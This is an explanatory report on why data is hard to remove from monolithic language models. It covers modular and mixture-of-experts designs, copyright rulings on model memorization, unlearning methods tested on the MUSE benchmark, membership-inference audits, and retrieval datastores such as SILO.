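# Monolithic language models and modular, inspectable designs

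## What makes a language model monolithic, and what a module is

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most developers build one by collecting text from the web, books, code and other sources into a single pool, then adjusting a single set of numbers, the model's weights, until the network predicts that text well. They then use the whole model for every task. Shi (2026), in *Breaking the Language Model Monolith*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, calls such models monolithic and finds three faults in them. First, their knowledge is fixed at training and spread over billions of weights, so it goes out of date and contains errors, and updating it requires costly retraining. Second, they memorize private emails, medical records and copyrighted books, which are then very hard to remove. Third, they are opaque, so it is difficult to trace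 an output to the training data behind it, and data owners have no practical way to check whether a developer used their data or to have it removed.

Shi's remedy is to build models from modules, which are known parts that someone can remove, replace or switch off while the rest of the model still works. With colleagues at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Shi built FlexOlmo, a model assembled from parts trained by separate data owners. Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026) says the project aims to show that a language model "doesn't have to be a monolith". In its August newsletter, Ai2 (2025) repeated WIRED reporter Will Knight's remark that getting data out of a trained model is a bit like recovering the eggs from a finished cake. Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, said in the same issue that with FlexOlmo one could opt out "without any major damage at inference time", meaning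 while the finished model is in use.

Shi and Ai2 have a stake in modular designs, but the mathematics of training supports their complaint that data is hard to remove from a monolithic model. It is less clear whether modules also make a model less opaque, since being able to remove data does not show how it affected the model.

### Tokens, weights and experts

Text enters a model as tokens, small chunks that are often parts of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of transformer blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

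The weights start at random values. During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes a loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was. It also computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each weight were changed slightly on its own. The program then adjusts each weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called a gradient update, and training consists of a very large number of them.

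A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single feed-forward network in a block with several parallel ones, called experts. A small router multiplies the token's vector x by a matrix to get one score per expert, and only the few experts with the highest scores run. In Shi's notation, the layer's output is y = Σ softmax(r(x)ᵢ) Mᵢ(x), where r(x) holds the router's scores, Mᵢ is the i-th expert and the sum covers only the selected experts. The attention layers process every token whichever experts run, so their parameters are shared.

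An ordinary MoE is still a monolithic model, even though it has separate parts. Developers usually train all the experts and the router together on pooled data. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models designed to be readable from the start, notes that developers typically tune experts and routing for load balancing, which means spreading the work evenly across the experts. That goal does not tie an expert to a particular subject or source. A source is the unit of training data that someone may want to control, such as a document or a publisher's archive.

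Training proceeds in stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. Ai2 has published the whole process for its own monolithic model family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, followed by mid-training on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. A shorter stage then prepares the model to handle long documents. Post-training turns the result into an assistant or a step-by-step reasoner, using worked examples, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. The stages overlap in their data. The Olmo team already included instruction data and reasoning traces in mid-training, and a training mix may repeat some documents several times, so one source can enter a model at more than one point.

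For the 32-billion-weight reasoning model, all this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million, not counting the research that produced the recipe. Retraining the model from scratch to remove a pre-training document would mean paying most of that again, because every later stage builds on pre-training.

### Why every source reaches every weight

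A model with two weights is enough to show why there is no shortcut. Suppose it predicts a number as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero. Sources A and B each contain one example, with inputs (1, 1) for A and (1, 2) for B. The correct answer is 10 in both cases. If the loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, an update adds to each weight 0.1 times the shortfall (the correct answer minus the prediction) times that weight's input.

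Train on A first. The prediction is 0, the shortfall is 10, and both weights rise to 1. Now train on B. The prediction is 1 + 2 = 3, the shortfall is 7, and the weights rise by 0.7 and 1.4, to (1.7, 2.4). A developer who kept a log might try to remove A by subtracting its update, which gives (0.7, 1.4). But a model that had never met A would have faced a shortfall of 10 on B's example and moved to (1, 2). Source A changed the weights directly, and it also changed the size of the step that B caused. In general form, with η for the step size and ∇L for the gradient, the weights after two updates are

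w₀ − η∇L_A(w₀) − η∇L_B(w₀ − η∇L_A(w₀)),

and A sits inside B's term. After millions of updates it sits inside all of them.

If training alternates between A and B until both predictions are right, the weights settle at (10, 0). If it uses only B, they settle at (2, 4), which can't be worked out from (10, 0) alone.

Suppose instead that A and B each train their own pair of weights, both starting from zero. A's pair settles at (5, 5) and B's at (2, 4). Deleting A's pair now leaves exactly what training on B alone would have produced. The difficulty has moved elsewhere, to using the two pairs together:

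| Training | Weights | Prediction on A (correct: 10) | Prediction on B (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together on A and B | (10, 0) | 10 | 10 |
| On B alone | (2, 4) | 6 | 10 |
| Apart, then added up | (7, 9) | 16 | 25 |
| Apart, with a router that picks the matching pair | (5, 5) or (2, 4) | 10 | 10 |

When parts are trained separately, adding their outputs together overshoots badly. A router fixes this if it sends each input to the right part. Even then, neither separately trained pair contains the single rule for both sources that joint training found.

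Real training is less predictable than the toy example. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that the order of the data is random, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. A removal method therefore cannot aim at one correct set of weights. Their definition instead requires that training on a source and then removing it yield the same distribution of models as training without it. Retraining from scratch without the source meets this standard by construction, so it serves as the baseline for methods that need less computation. Unlearning methods try to meet the standard by editing the finished model, but those that Shi and colleagues tested fall well short of it.

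Bourtoule and colleagues instead split the training in advance. They divided the data into separate shards, trained one model on each, and combined their predictions by vote. A deletion request then required retraining only the model whose shard held the data. On a simple classification task with 20 shards, this handled eight requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On the harder ImageNet image-recognition task, the speed-up shrank to 1.36 times and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model was trained on too little data. Starting from an already trained network reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points. These were classifiers, not language models, but larger systems face a similar trade-off. Sharing parameters recovers much of the quality lost by separating the models, but whatever the shared parameters have learned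 cannot be removed.

### Separable and inspectable are different properties

A part of a language model is separable if someone can remove or swap it without breaking the rest of the model. It is inspectable if a person can read and test its role in producing an output. Descriptions of modular models often treat these two properties as one. Shi, for example, describes components that can be "independently developed, inspected, updated, and composed", as if separable components were also inspectable.

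Software engineers expected the same two benefits from modules half a century ago. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) lists among the expected benefits of modular programming that one module can be changed drastically without touching the others, and that the system can be studied one module at a time. Parnas then divides a small indexing program in two ways. When each processing step is a module, changing how the program stores its lines forces changes in every module, and a reader of the output module has to understand something of the modules before it. When each module hides one design decision, the storage change affects only one module. Parnas thinks the second version is also easier to understand piece by piece, but calls this a "subjective judgment", whereas anyone can count the modules that a change affects.

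In software, the two benefits usually come together because a programmer writes both a module's boundary and its contents. The developer of a neural network can define a module's boundary, but gradient updates determine its contents, and the module can work without anyone understanding those contents.

The expert modules in FlexOlmo are separable to a useful degree. Shi reports that removing one lowers performance on that expert's own subject and leaves unrelated tasks largely unaffected. An expert's owner knows which data went into it, and an observer can see the router sending mathematical text to the mathematics expert. But the seven added experts take the model from 7 billion weights to 37 billion, a little over four billion each, and none of those weights comes with a stated meaning. In their survey, Gao and colleagues credit explicit modules with a "traceable computational pathway".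 That phrase fairly describes knowing which expert ran, but not knowing what the expert did, and they also warn that structure does not guarantee clear meaning.

The reverse case, a part that a person can read but not cleanly remove, is easiest to see in a very small network. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained networks that compress 16 input features into a four-dimensional layer and then reconstruct them. Every feature has a known meaning, but because there are more features than dimensions, the features have to share directions, an arrangement known as superposition. In one set of 30 networks, the researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of the same axis. Removing B's direction eliminated B, and the network's score for telling inputs with B from inputs without it fell from 0.853 to 0.499, about what guessing would give. But it also more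 than doubled the error on A, from 0.0203 to 0.0457.

If the directions of A and B have cosine ρ, removing B's direction leaves A with a fraction 1 − ρ² of its squared length, which is zero when the two are exactly opposite. If they are only nearly opposite, a skewed projection can delete B and keep A whole, but it has to amplify some signals by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), or about 2.3 at ρ = −0.9. Samanta and colleagues also tried leaving the compressed layer alone and retraining the output to suppress B. This preserved A but did not remove B, since restoring a single number in the output stage brought the detection score from 0.504 back to 0.820.

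The researchers imposed this arrangement. In experiments where they did not, near-opposite pairs appeared in 13 of 240 networks when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 when the data made A and B least likely to occur together.

Large models are harder to examine this directly, but there is related evidence. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, a good number of which people can name. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) took 300 such features in each of four language models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B, and added each feature's direction to the model's activity to see what else changed. This steering was "rarely clean" because adding the same direction could have different effects in different contexts and disturb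 unrelated features. In GPT-2-small, the best predictor of these side effects was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood was, which is consistent with features sharing directions. The evidence is indirect because Duan added features rather than deleting them, and chose them by how often they were active rather than by how well a person could name them.

### Five questions for any modular design

Designs called modular differ widely in what the unit is, which parts stay shared, what removing a unit guarantees, what a person can read, and what drawbacks the design has.

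A module may cover a document, an archive, a domain such as mathematics, a capability or a single concept. A removal request may not match what a module covers. For example, a module that holds all of fiction is little help to a novelist who wants one book removed, unless someone will retrain the module without that book.

Removing a module does not remove information held in the parts of the model that stay shared. If a newspaper's articles also appeared in the web crawl used to train the base model, removing the newspaper's module leaves what the base learned from them. Information from a source can also end up outside its module while the parts train together. Both are forms of leakage, and both can happen even when a diagram of the design shows clear boundaries between modules.

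Guarantees of removal vary in strength. If the remaining weights never depended on a source, deleting its module is equivalent to never having trained on it. Otherwise, a developer may show that the edited model is statistically close to the retraining baseline, or only that it no longer produces the material. The experiment with A and B shows that the latter is weak evidence. The strength of the guarantee also depends on whether any weights are deleted. *CRISP* (2025), a paper on removing concepts from models, points out that suppressing a concept while the model runs leaves the parameters unchanged. Anyone who holds the weights can then stop suppressing it, but they cannot switch an expert back on if its weights have been deleted from the file.

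A person reading a modular model may learn only where a module's data came from, or which modules ran on a given token. An inspectable part also has a stated role, and a person can change the part and check whether the output changes as that role predicts. Data attribution, which means tracing an output to the training data that influenced it, differs from both and does not require modules. Ettinger and colleagues present it as a benefit of publishing all the training data for Olmo 3, which is a monolithic model.

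Modular designs can take more training time and memory, run more slowly and be less accurate, and the size of these differences depends heavily on the comparison. Beating the base model it was built from is an easy test for a modular model, because it has been trained on more data. A harder test is to compare it with a monolithic model trained on all the same data with the same computing budget. Data filtering, which leaves a source out before training starts, also belongs in the comparison because it takes far fewer resources than a modular design when the source's owner objects in time.

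## Removing data from a monolithic model after training

A novelist who finds that a chatbot can recite pages of one of their books might ask the company that runs it to remove the book. The company can delete its own copy of the text in minutes. Courts have begun to rule on whether it must also do something about the weights, and their rulings conflict. If it must, no known method takes little compute and achieves what retraining without the book would.

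### What the law can require

The best-known right to deletion, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets individuals demand, with some exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. A novelist could use it to have a home address erased, but it would be little help in withdrawing a novel. Machine-learning researchers often assume that the right extends from a dataset to the models trained on it, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) call this "still very much up for debate" in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They cite a 2019 case in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. If courts treat models the same way, blocking certain outputs might be enough.

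Copyright law applies to the text of a book, and the dispute is over whether a model's weights contain a copy of it. Two courts gave opposite answers a week apart in November 2025.

In Munich, the German music collecting society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data, and simple requests, such as asking for a song's chorus, made ChatGPT produce them almost word for word. The court held that memorizing the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that an exception for text and data mining covered the copying needed to assemble the training data but not the training. OpenAI had argued that GEMA must identify where in the model the text was stored. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The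 Regional Court In Munich*, the court found it sufficient that the model could generate recognizable lyrics. Requiring GEMA to locate the text would have made such claims almost impossible, since no one can say which of a model's weights hold a given song. But the court relied on how easily the model produced the lyrics, so an author whose book the model can't reproduce would have a weaker case.

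The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI maintains the court misunderstands the technology, because its models learn statistical relationships and hold no copies that anyone can simply retrieve.

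The High Court in London took a view closer to OpenAI's in a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts concerned. The court still had to decide whether the model itself was an "infringing copy". It held that the model was not, because it does not contain or store copies of the images (BananaIP, *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*). The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025 (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*), and Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

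The Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a US company whose model generates music, over six works from GEMA's repertoire. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court likened the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but keeps a recognizable version of the original. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop storing the six works "as parameters or other data structures inside the model" and to stop offering that model in Germany. The judgment is not yet enforceable, according to JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music*.

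### Why the whole model may have to go

The Suno order concerns six works, but it affects the whole model because Suno cannot remove six songs from the weights. The company can train a new model without them, withdraw the existing one from Germany, or try to convince a court that an edited version no longer contains them. Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court*, a commentary on the OpenAI case, suggests output filters, licenses and retraining for future versions, none of which removes anything from the current weights.

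US regulators have ordered companies to delete whole models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Everalbum, whose photo app had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, and required it to delete the models and algorithms it had built even partly from those customers' biometric data. A year later the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without proper parental consent. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that an authority may order a company to erase the unlawfully processed part of a dataset. Where that is impossible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate.

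If a regulator ordered a company to delete only the dataset, the company would keep what it had gained from the data. That gain is spread through the model's weights, so only deleting the entire model is certain to remove it. Bogen and colleagues think that erasing a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17, because the data of thousands of other people went into it too. Unless unlearning works, an authority has few options between leaving the weights alone and ordering their destruction.

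### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without the source being removed, or using another method that provides the same guarantee. The sharded training of Bourtoule and colleagues provides that guarantee, but a developer can't apply it to a monolithic model that has already been trained.

Approximate unlearning edits the trained weights and aims to produce a model close to one retrained without the data. Some methods come with a proof that the result is statistically close to retraining, but nearly all of those proofs concern classifiers and similar models. For language models, developers mostly use methods without such guarantees and then test the result.

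The simplest of these is gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. For each passage from the book, a program moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss instead of lowering it:

w ← w + η∇L(w).

Repeating this over the whole book makes the text less and less probable, but the method has no built-in stopping point. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the loss is −log p, which has no upper limit. The step applied to that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.99 at p = 0.01. The largest steps therefore come after the model has already lost the text, and they change weights that the model needs for everything else.

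Negative preference optimization (NPO) adds a brake. It treats the book as an example of what the model should not write, and compares the model with its own earlier state. Let r be the passage's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. With a little rearranging, the loss that NPO minimizes for one passage is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β controls how soon the brake takes hold. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, the factor is also 1, and the two methods are identical. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the factor falls to about 0.18 once r reaches 10⁻¹⁰. That sounds remote, but a passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a passage of 100 tokens gets there when each token has become about a fifth less likely.

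Neither method's objective covers the text that the model should keep, so developers often add a second term. This term either continues ordinary training on that text or penalizes any change in the model's predictions on it.

### The MUSE test

*MUSE* (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation), a benchmark by Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), uses two bodies of text that its 7-billion-weight base models had not seen: the Harry Potter novels, and BBC News articles published after August 2023. The researchers trained each base model further on the text to be forgotten together with related text to be kept, which was a fan-written encyclopedia about the series for the novels and other BBC articles for the news. The retraining baseline was the same base model trained only on the text to be kept. It took little computation because the researchers had to repeat only this last stage of training.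 Repeating that stage would not be enough to remove a book that entered during pre-training.

Three of the six criteria reflect what a data owner wants. The model should not continue passages from the removed text word for word. Lee and colleagues tested this by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring the overlap between its continuation and the real one. The model should also not be able to answer questions about the text, and no statistical test should reveal that the text was ever in the training data. The other three criteria matter to the company running the model, which wants it to keep its other knowledge and to handle large removals and repeated requests.

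Six of the eight algorithms are versions of gradient ascent and NPO, each used alone or with one of the two added terms. The seventh, task vector, overtrains a copy of the model on the book and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The eighth, Who's Harry Potter, also overtrains a copy, but uses it only to correct the original model's predictions as it generates text. The table gives the results for the first four criteria. A privacy score between −5 and 5 counts as a pass.

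| Method | Books: word-for-word recall | Books: answers about the novels | Books: kept knowledge | Books: privacy | News: kept knowledge | News: privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the text | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −25.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Gradient ascent, training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 | −26.5 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
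| Gradient ascent, penalty for changes on kept text | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 | −40.2 | 44.8 | −96.1 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −24.3 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO, training on kept text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 | −30.8 | 40.5 | 105.8 |
| NPO, penalty for changes on kept text | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 | −43.5 | 45.4 | −95.8 |
| Task vector | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 | −57.5 | 55.8 | −99.8 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 56.5 | 28.3 | 109.6 |

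The goal is to match the retrained model's scores, which are not zero. That model was never trained on the novels but scored 28.9 on questions about them, presumably because it had been trained on the encyclopedia and could guess. A score of zero therefore means that the method has gone too far. Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO both went too far and destroyed everything the model should have kept, so NPO's safeguard was not enough on its own. Task vector left the novels almost untouched. NPO with the penalty came close to the retrained model on both kinds of memory of the novels, but it scored only 44.6 on related knowledge, against 74.5 for the retrained model.

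The model's remaining knowledge fell further when Lee and colleagues enlarged the news text to be forgotten from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and also when they separately made four removals in a row. The loss on News was 26% to 39% for the larger removal and 36% to 55% after four requests, according to an appendix to Shi's dissertation. These figures are rough at best. The highest is for plain gradient ascent, which had left the model with no retained knowledge to lose, and several other scores in the same table differ from those in the original paper.

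### How suppression gives a text away

The privacy scores come from a membership test, which tries to establish whether a text was in a model's training data. This one is called Min-K% Prob, and Shi and colleagues had developed it earlier. Text that a model has never seen usually contains a few tokens to which it gives very low probability, such as a rare name or an odd turn of phrase. Training on the text raises the probability of those tokens. For a text X, let S be the k% of its tokens with the lowest probabilities. The score is their average log-probability:

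Min-K%(X) = (1/|S|) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens xᵢ in S.

For example, a ten-token sentence might have eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 whether or not the model was trained on it, and two with a probability of 0.1 if it was and 0.001 if it wasn't. Setting k to 20 selects the two least likely tokens. The average log-probability of those two differs by 4.6 between the two cases, compared with 0.92 for all ten tokens, so the signal is much easier to see.

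Shi reports tests of Min-K% Prob on Wikipedia articles about events before and after the models' training cut-offs. The measure was AUC, the chance that a test ranks a random training text above a random unseen one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 across five models, compared with 0.67 for the plain average over all tokens. On the largest LLaMA model, it scored only 0.61 for texts under 50 tokens and 0.76 for texts of 200 or more.

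In MUSE, the test compares the forgotten text with similar text that the model never saw. A retrained model has seen neither, so the AUC should be near 0.5, and on News it was 0.47. The privacy score is the percentage by which an unlearned model departs from that:

100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

MUSE orients the AUC so that the original model's value is near 0, which gives a score close to −100. A negative score therefore means the forgotten text is still too probable, and a positive score means it has become less probable than text the model has never seen.

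More gradient ascent therefore doesn't solve the problem. A model that wasn't trained on Harry Potter still gives the ordinary words in it ordinary probabilities, because it has learned English. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of whatever comes next in a passage, including words like "the" and "said". If it runs too long, the book becomes less probable than any comparable book the model wasn't trained on, and the obvious explanation is deliberate suppression. On News, gradient ascent with continued training on the kept articles scored 108.1, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. Anyone running the test could identify the forgotten articles almost as reliably as before by looking for the least probable text instead of the most probable. A novelist may not mind this, and might even welcome the evidence, but it matters more to a patient whose record helped to train a diagnostic model,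 because being in the training data can by itself link the patient to the disease.

None of the eight algorithms scored within the permitted range on either set. Plain gradient ascent came closest, at 5.2 on News, but the resulting model was useless and probably assigned equally low probability to seen and unseen articles. Only the retrained model passed, which was almost guaranteed because the score measures distance from that model. The useful finding is how far the eight algorithms missed the range, with scores both above and below it.

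### Newer methods and closer audits

Some methods published in 2026 do better. *GROM* (2026) edits the model in one step without gradients and scores −3.80 on News and −0.22 on Books, both within the range. It also cuts word-for-word recall of the novels to 2.40, well below the retrained model's level, so the edited model does not fully match the retrained one. *Nullify* (2026) steers the model's internal activity instead of training it further, and just misses the range on News with −5.18. Someone with the weights might be able to run the model without the steering.

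*RA²* (2026) shows that a model's answers can be misleading on their own. On Books, it brings word-for-word recall to 12.89 and question answering to 26.32. Both are close to the retrained model's scores and suggest that the novels have been removed. But its privacy score is −58.15, almost the same as the untreated model's −57.50.

Even a good privacy score is limited evidence, because it comes from one test that looks only at output probabilities. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, point out that membership tests often do little better than guessing on large language models, so a model might pass because the test is weak. They instead trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to tell from the model's internal vectors whether a text belonged to the set the model was supposed to have forgotten. The probe found traces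 of that set after all the major unlearning algorithms they tried, both on MUSE and on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles.

Goel and colleagues then separated the information that unlearning had removed from the information that the original and treated models still shared. The more the two models shared, the more vulnerable the treated model was to attacks that try to reconstruct the forgotten data. The probe result should be interpreted with care because a classifier can also separate two sets of texts by subject, so the most informative comparison is with the same probe on a retrained model. The audit predates *GROM* and *Nullify*, so it does not show whether they leave similar traces.

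A novelist may care more about what a model writes after unlearning than about what remains in its internal vectors. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested NPO with EU copyright law in mind, on models trained with English and Dutch stories. Exact matches fell to zero, but other similarities, including those in the fictional world, did not return to the level of a model not trained on those stories. Some of the remaining similarity may be lawful, since copyright protects how a work expresses its ideas but not the ideas themselves. The study concludes that unlearning lowers the risk of infringement but does not guarantee compliance.

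### Would perfect removal be enough?

Bogen and colleagues argue that better algorithms would still fail to meet many of policymakers' expectations for unlearning. They distinguish removal, which concerns the data that shaped the weights, from suppression, which concerns what the model or the system around it outputs. Information can remain in the weights after suppression, as *RA²* illustrates, and removing data can leave the output mostly unchanged. They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data includes people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, from places such as Disney World, and the model can draw a recognizable Mickey Mouse without having been trained on any of Disney's own unlicensed images.

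Someone also has to decide what counts as the source. Deleting every copy of a novel leaves reviews, quotations, summaries and fan fiction. Deleting those too would remove material that other people wrote and may have had every right to publish. The same problem weakens retraining as evidence in court. If a developer retrains without a plaintiff's work and the new model still produces something similar, this would not rule out the work as the cause, because the similarity may come from other copies or derivative works left in the data. A different output would not prove that the work was the cause either, because randomness in training could also explain the change.

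A user can put removed information back into the prompt, and the model can then reason with it. The model can also infer a person's health from what it learned about similar people, even after that person's own data is gone. Developers sometimes hope to improve safety by making a model unlearn how to synthesize toxic molecules, but this knowledge can follow from school chemistry, and harmless answers can still help someone with harmful plans. Filters have another problem, since a filter that blocks Spider-Man must contain enough information to recognize him.

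These arguments count against treating unlearning as a complete solution, but not against narrower uses. A person who objects that a company used their data without permission may want only removal, and Bogen and colleagues accept that suppressing outputs may then be irrelevant. An author who objects only to the model reciting their work may be satisfied with suppression, which most of the algorithms in MUSE achieved, though they made the model somewhat worse in other ways. The law does not always require perfection, and Bogen and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts.

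They also predicted in 2024 that technical solutions were unlikely to improve significantly any time soon. *GROM*'s privacy scores suggest that this was too pessimistic on at least one measure. Goel and colleagues accept that current tests are superficial, but they propose auditing a model's internal states more rigorously rather than giving up on unlearning. Under either response, removing data is still different from preventing output, and this is true of modular models too. At best, deleting a module produces the same model as retraining without the data, and in MUSE the retrained model could still answer some questions about Harry Potter. The same holds for NULLs, a design with one removable mask per document, which researchers have tried on the same novels.

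## Keeping text in a datastore outside the weights

Because text is so hard to remove from a model's weights, a developer might leave it out of training and keep it in a datastore, a searchable collection that the model consults while it runs. Removing a novel then means deleting its entries. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) tried this on a modest scale in *SILO Language Models*. They trained their model's weights only on text that carried little legal risk, and kept riskier material, such as copyrighted books, news and medical notes, in a datastore.

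### Mixing the predictions

One way to use a datastore comes from Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*. They ran a collection of text through a trained model once. For every token in the collection, they stored the vector that the model had computed from the preceding words, together with the token itself. When the model has to continue a new text, a search finds the stored vectors nearest to the current one. Each of these neighbors votes for the token stored with it, and a neighbor at distance d has a weight proportional to e⁻ᵈ. The votes add up to a probability for each token, which the system mixes with the model's own:

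p = λ·p_datastore + (1−λ)·p_model.

λ sets how much weight the datastore gets in the model's predictions. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.25 on text like the model's training data, and at 0.65 on a kind of text the model wasn't trained on.

Suppose the datastore holds a novel, someone types "The lighthouse keeper's daughter is", the search returns just two neighbors, and λ is 0.5. The nearest passage, at distance 1, comes from the novel and continues with "Edda". The other, at distance 2, comes from a travel book and continues with "Anna". After scaling, the neighbors give "Edda" a probability of 0.73 and "Anna" 0.27. The model alone gives "Edda" a probability of 0.02, so the mixture gives it 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.375.

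Deleting the novel makes the travel book's passage the nearest and frees a place for a passage at distance 3 that continues with "Tom".

| Next word | Model alone | Datastore with the novel | Mixture with the novel | Datastore after deletion | Mixture after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edda | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Anna | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.185 | 0.73 | 0.415 |
| Tom | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
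| All other words | 0.83 | 0 | 0.415 | 0 | 0.415 |

No weight has changed, and the output is the same as if the novel had never entered the datastore. The remaining 0.01 for "Edda" comes from the weights. That is negligible here, but if the training data had included a review of the novel, the model alone might have given "Edda" 0.9. Deleting the novel would then leave "Edda" at 0.45, still the most likely word.

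Deleting text from the datastore removes its influence only if the weights were not also trained on it. In their first experiments, Khandelwal and colleagues trained the model on the same text they put in the datastore, because they wanted better predictions, not removable text. They also tested whether looking text up could replace training on it. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, with a datastore of about three billion, reached 13.73, while the same kind of model trained on all three billion reached 15.17. The substitution worked less well across domains. Adding a datastore of books to a model trained on Wikipedia cut its perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47, but a model trained on books reached 11.89.

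### Putting passages in the prompt

The other approach leaves the prediction to the model but gives it more to read. In Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, a retriever turns the prompt and every document into vectors and picks the documents most similar to the prompt. The system places each document in front of the prompt separately, runs the model once for each, and averages the predictions:

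p(y | x) = Σ λ(d, x) · p(y | d, x).

Here x is the prompt, y a possible next token and d a retrieved document. The weights λ(d, x) add up to 1 and are larger for documents more similar to the prompt. The model must run once for each document, but the method needs only its output probabilities, so it works on models available only through an online interface.

REPLUG improved the score of Codex, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. Retrieving documents from Wikipedia raised the score from 68.3% to 71.4%, and training the retriever to pick documents that helped a language model predict text raised it to 71.8%. Training the retriever also makes deletion less complete, because the retriever has weights too. If it trained on a document that is later deleted, the system can no longer retrieve that document, but the document still affects how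 the retriever searches.

### How SILO divided its text

SILO's main novelty was to give the weights and the datastore different text. Min and colleagues sorted text by license into four categories:

- Public-domain text has no copyright restrictions, either because the copyright has expired or because the creator has waived it.
- Permissively licensed software comes under licenses such as MIT, Apache and BSD, which allow almost any use on simple conditions, such as including a copy of the license.
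- Attribution-licensed text, such as Wikipedia, is free to use if the user credits the creator. Nobody has settled what that would require of a language model.
- Everything else counts as restricted, including web pages whose license is unclear.

The researchers trained three versions of the model and used the one trained on public-domain and permissively licensed text for their main experiments. That text came to 99.6 billion tokens, of which 59% was code, 27% legal text, 3% books and 0.2% news. The resulting model, with 1.3 billion weights, did well on the kinds of text that were common in its training data but poorly on others. Its perplexity on court opinions was 5.7, almost the same as the 5.6 of Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text. On news, its perplexity was 23.3, against 12.0 for Pythia.

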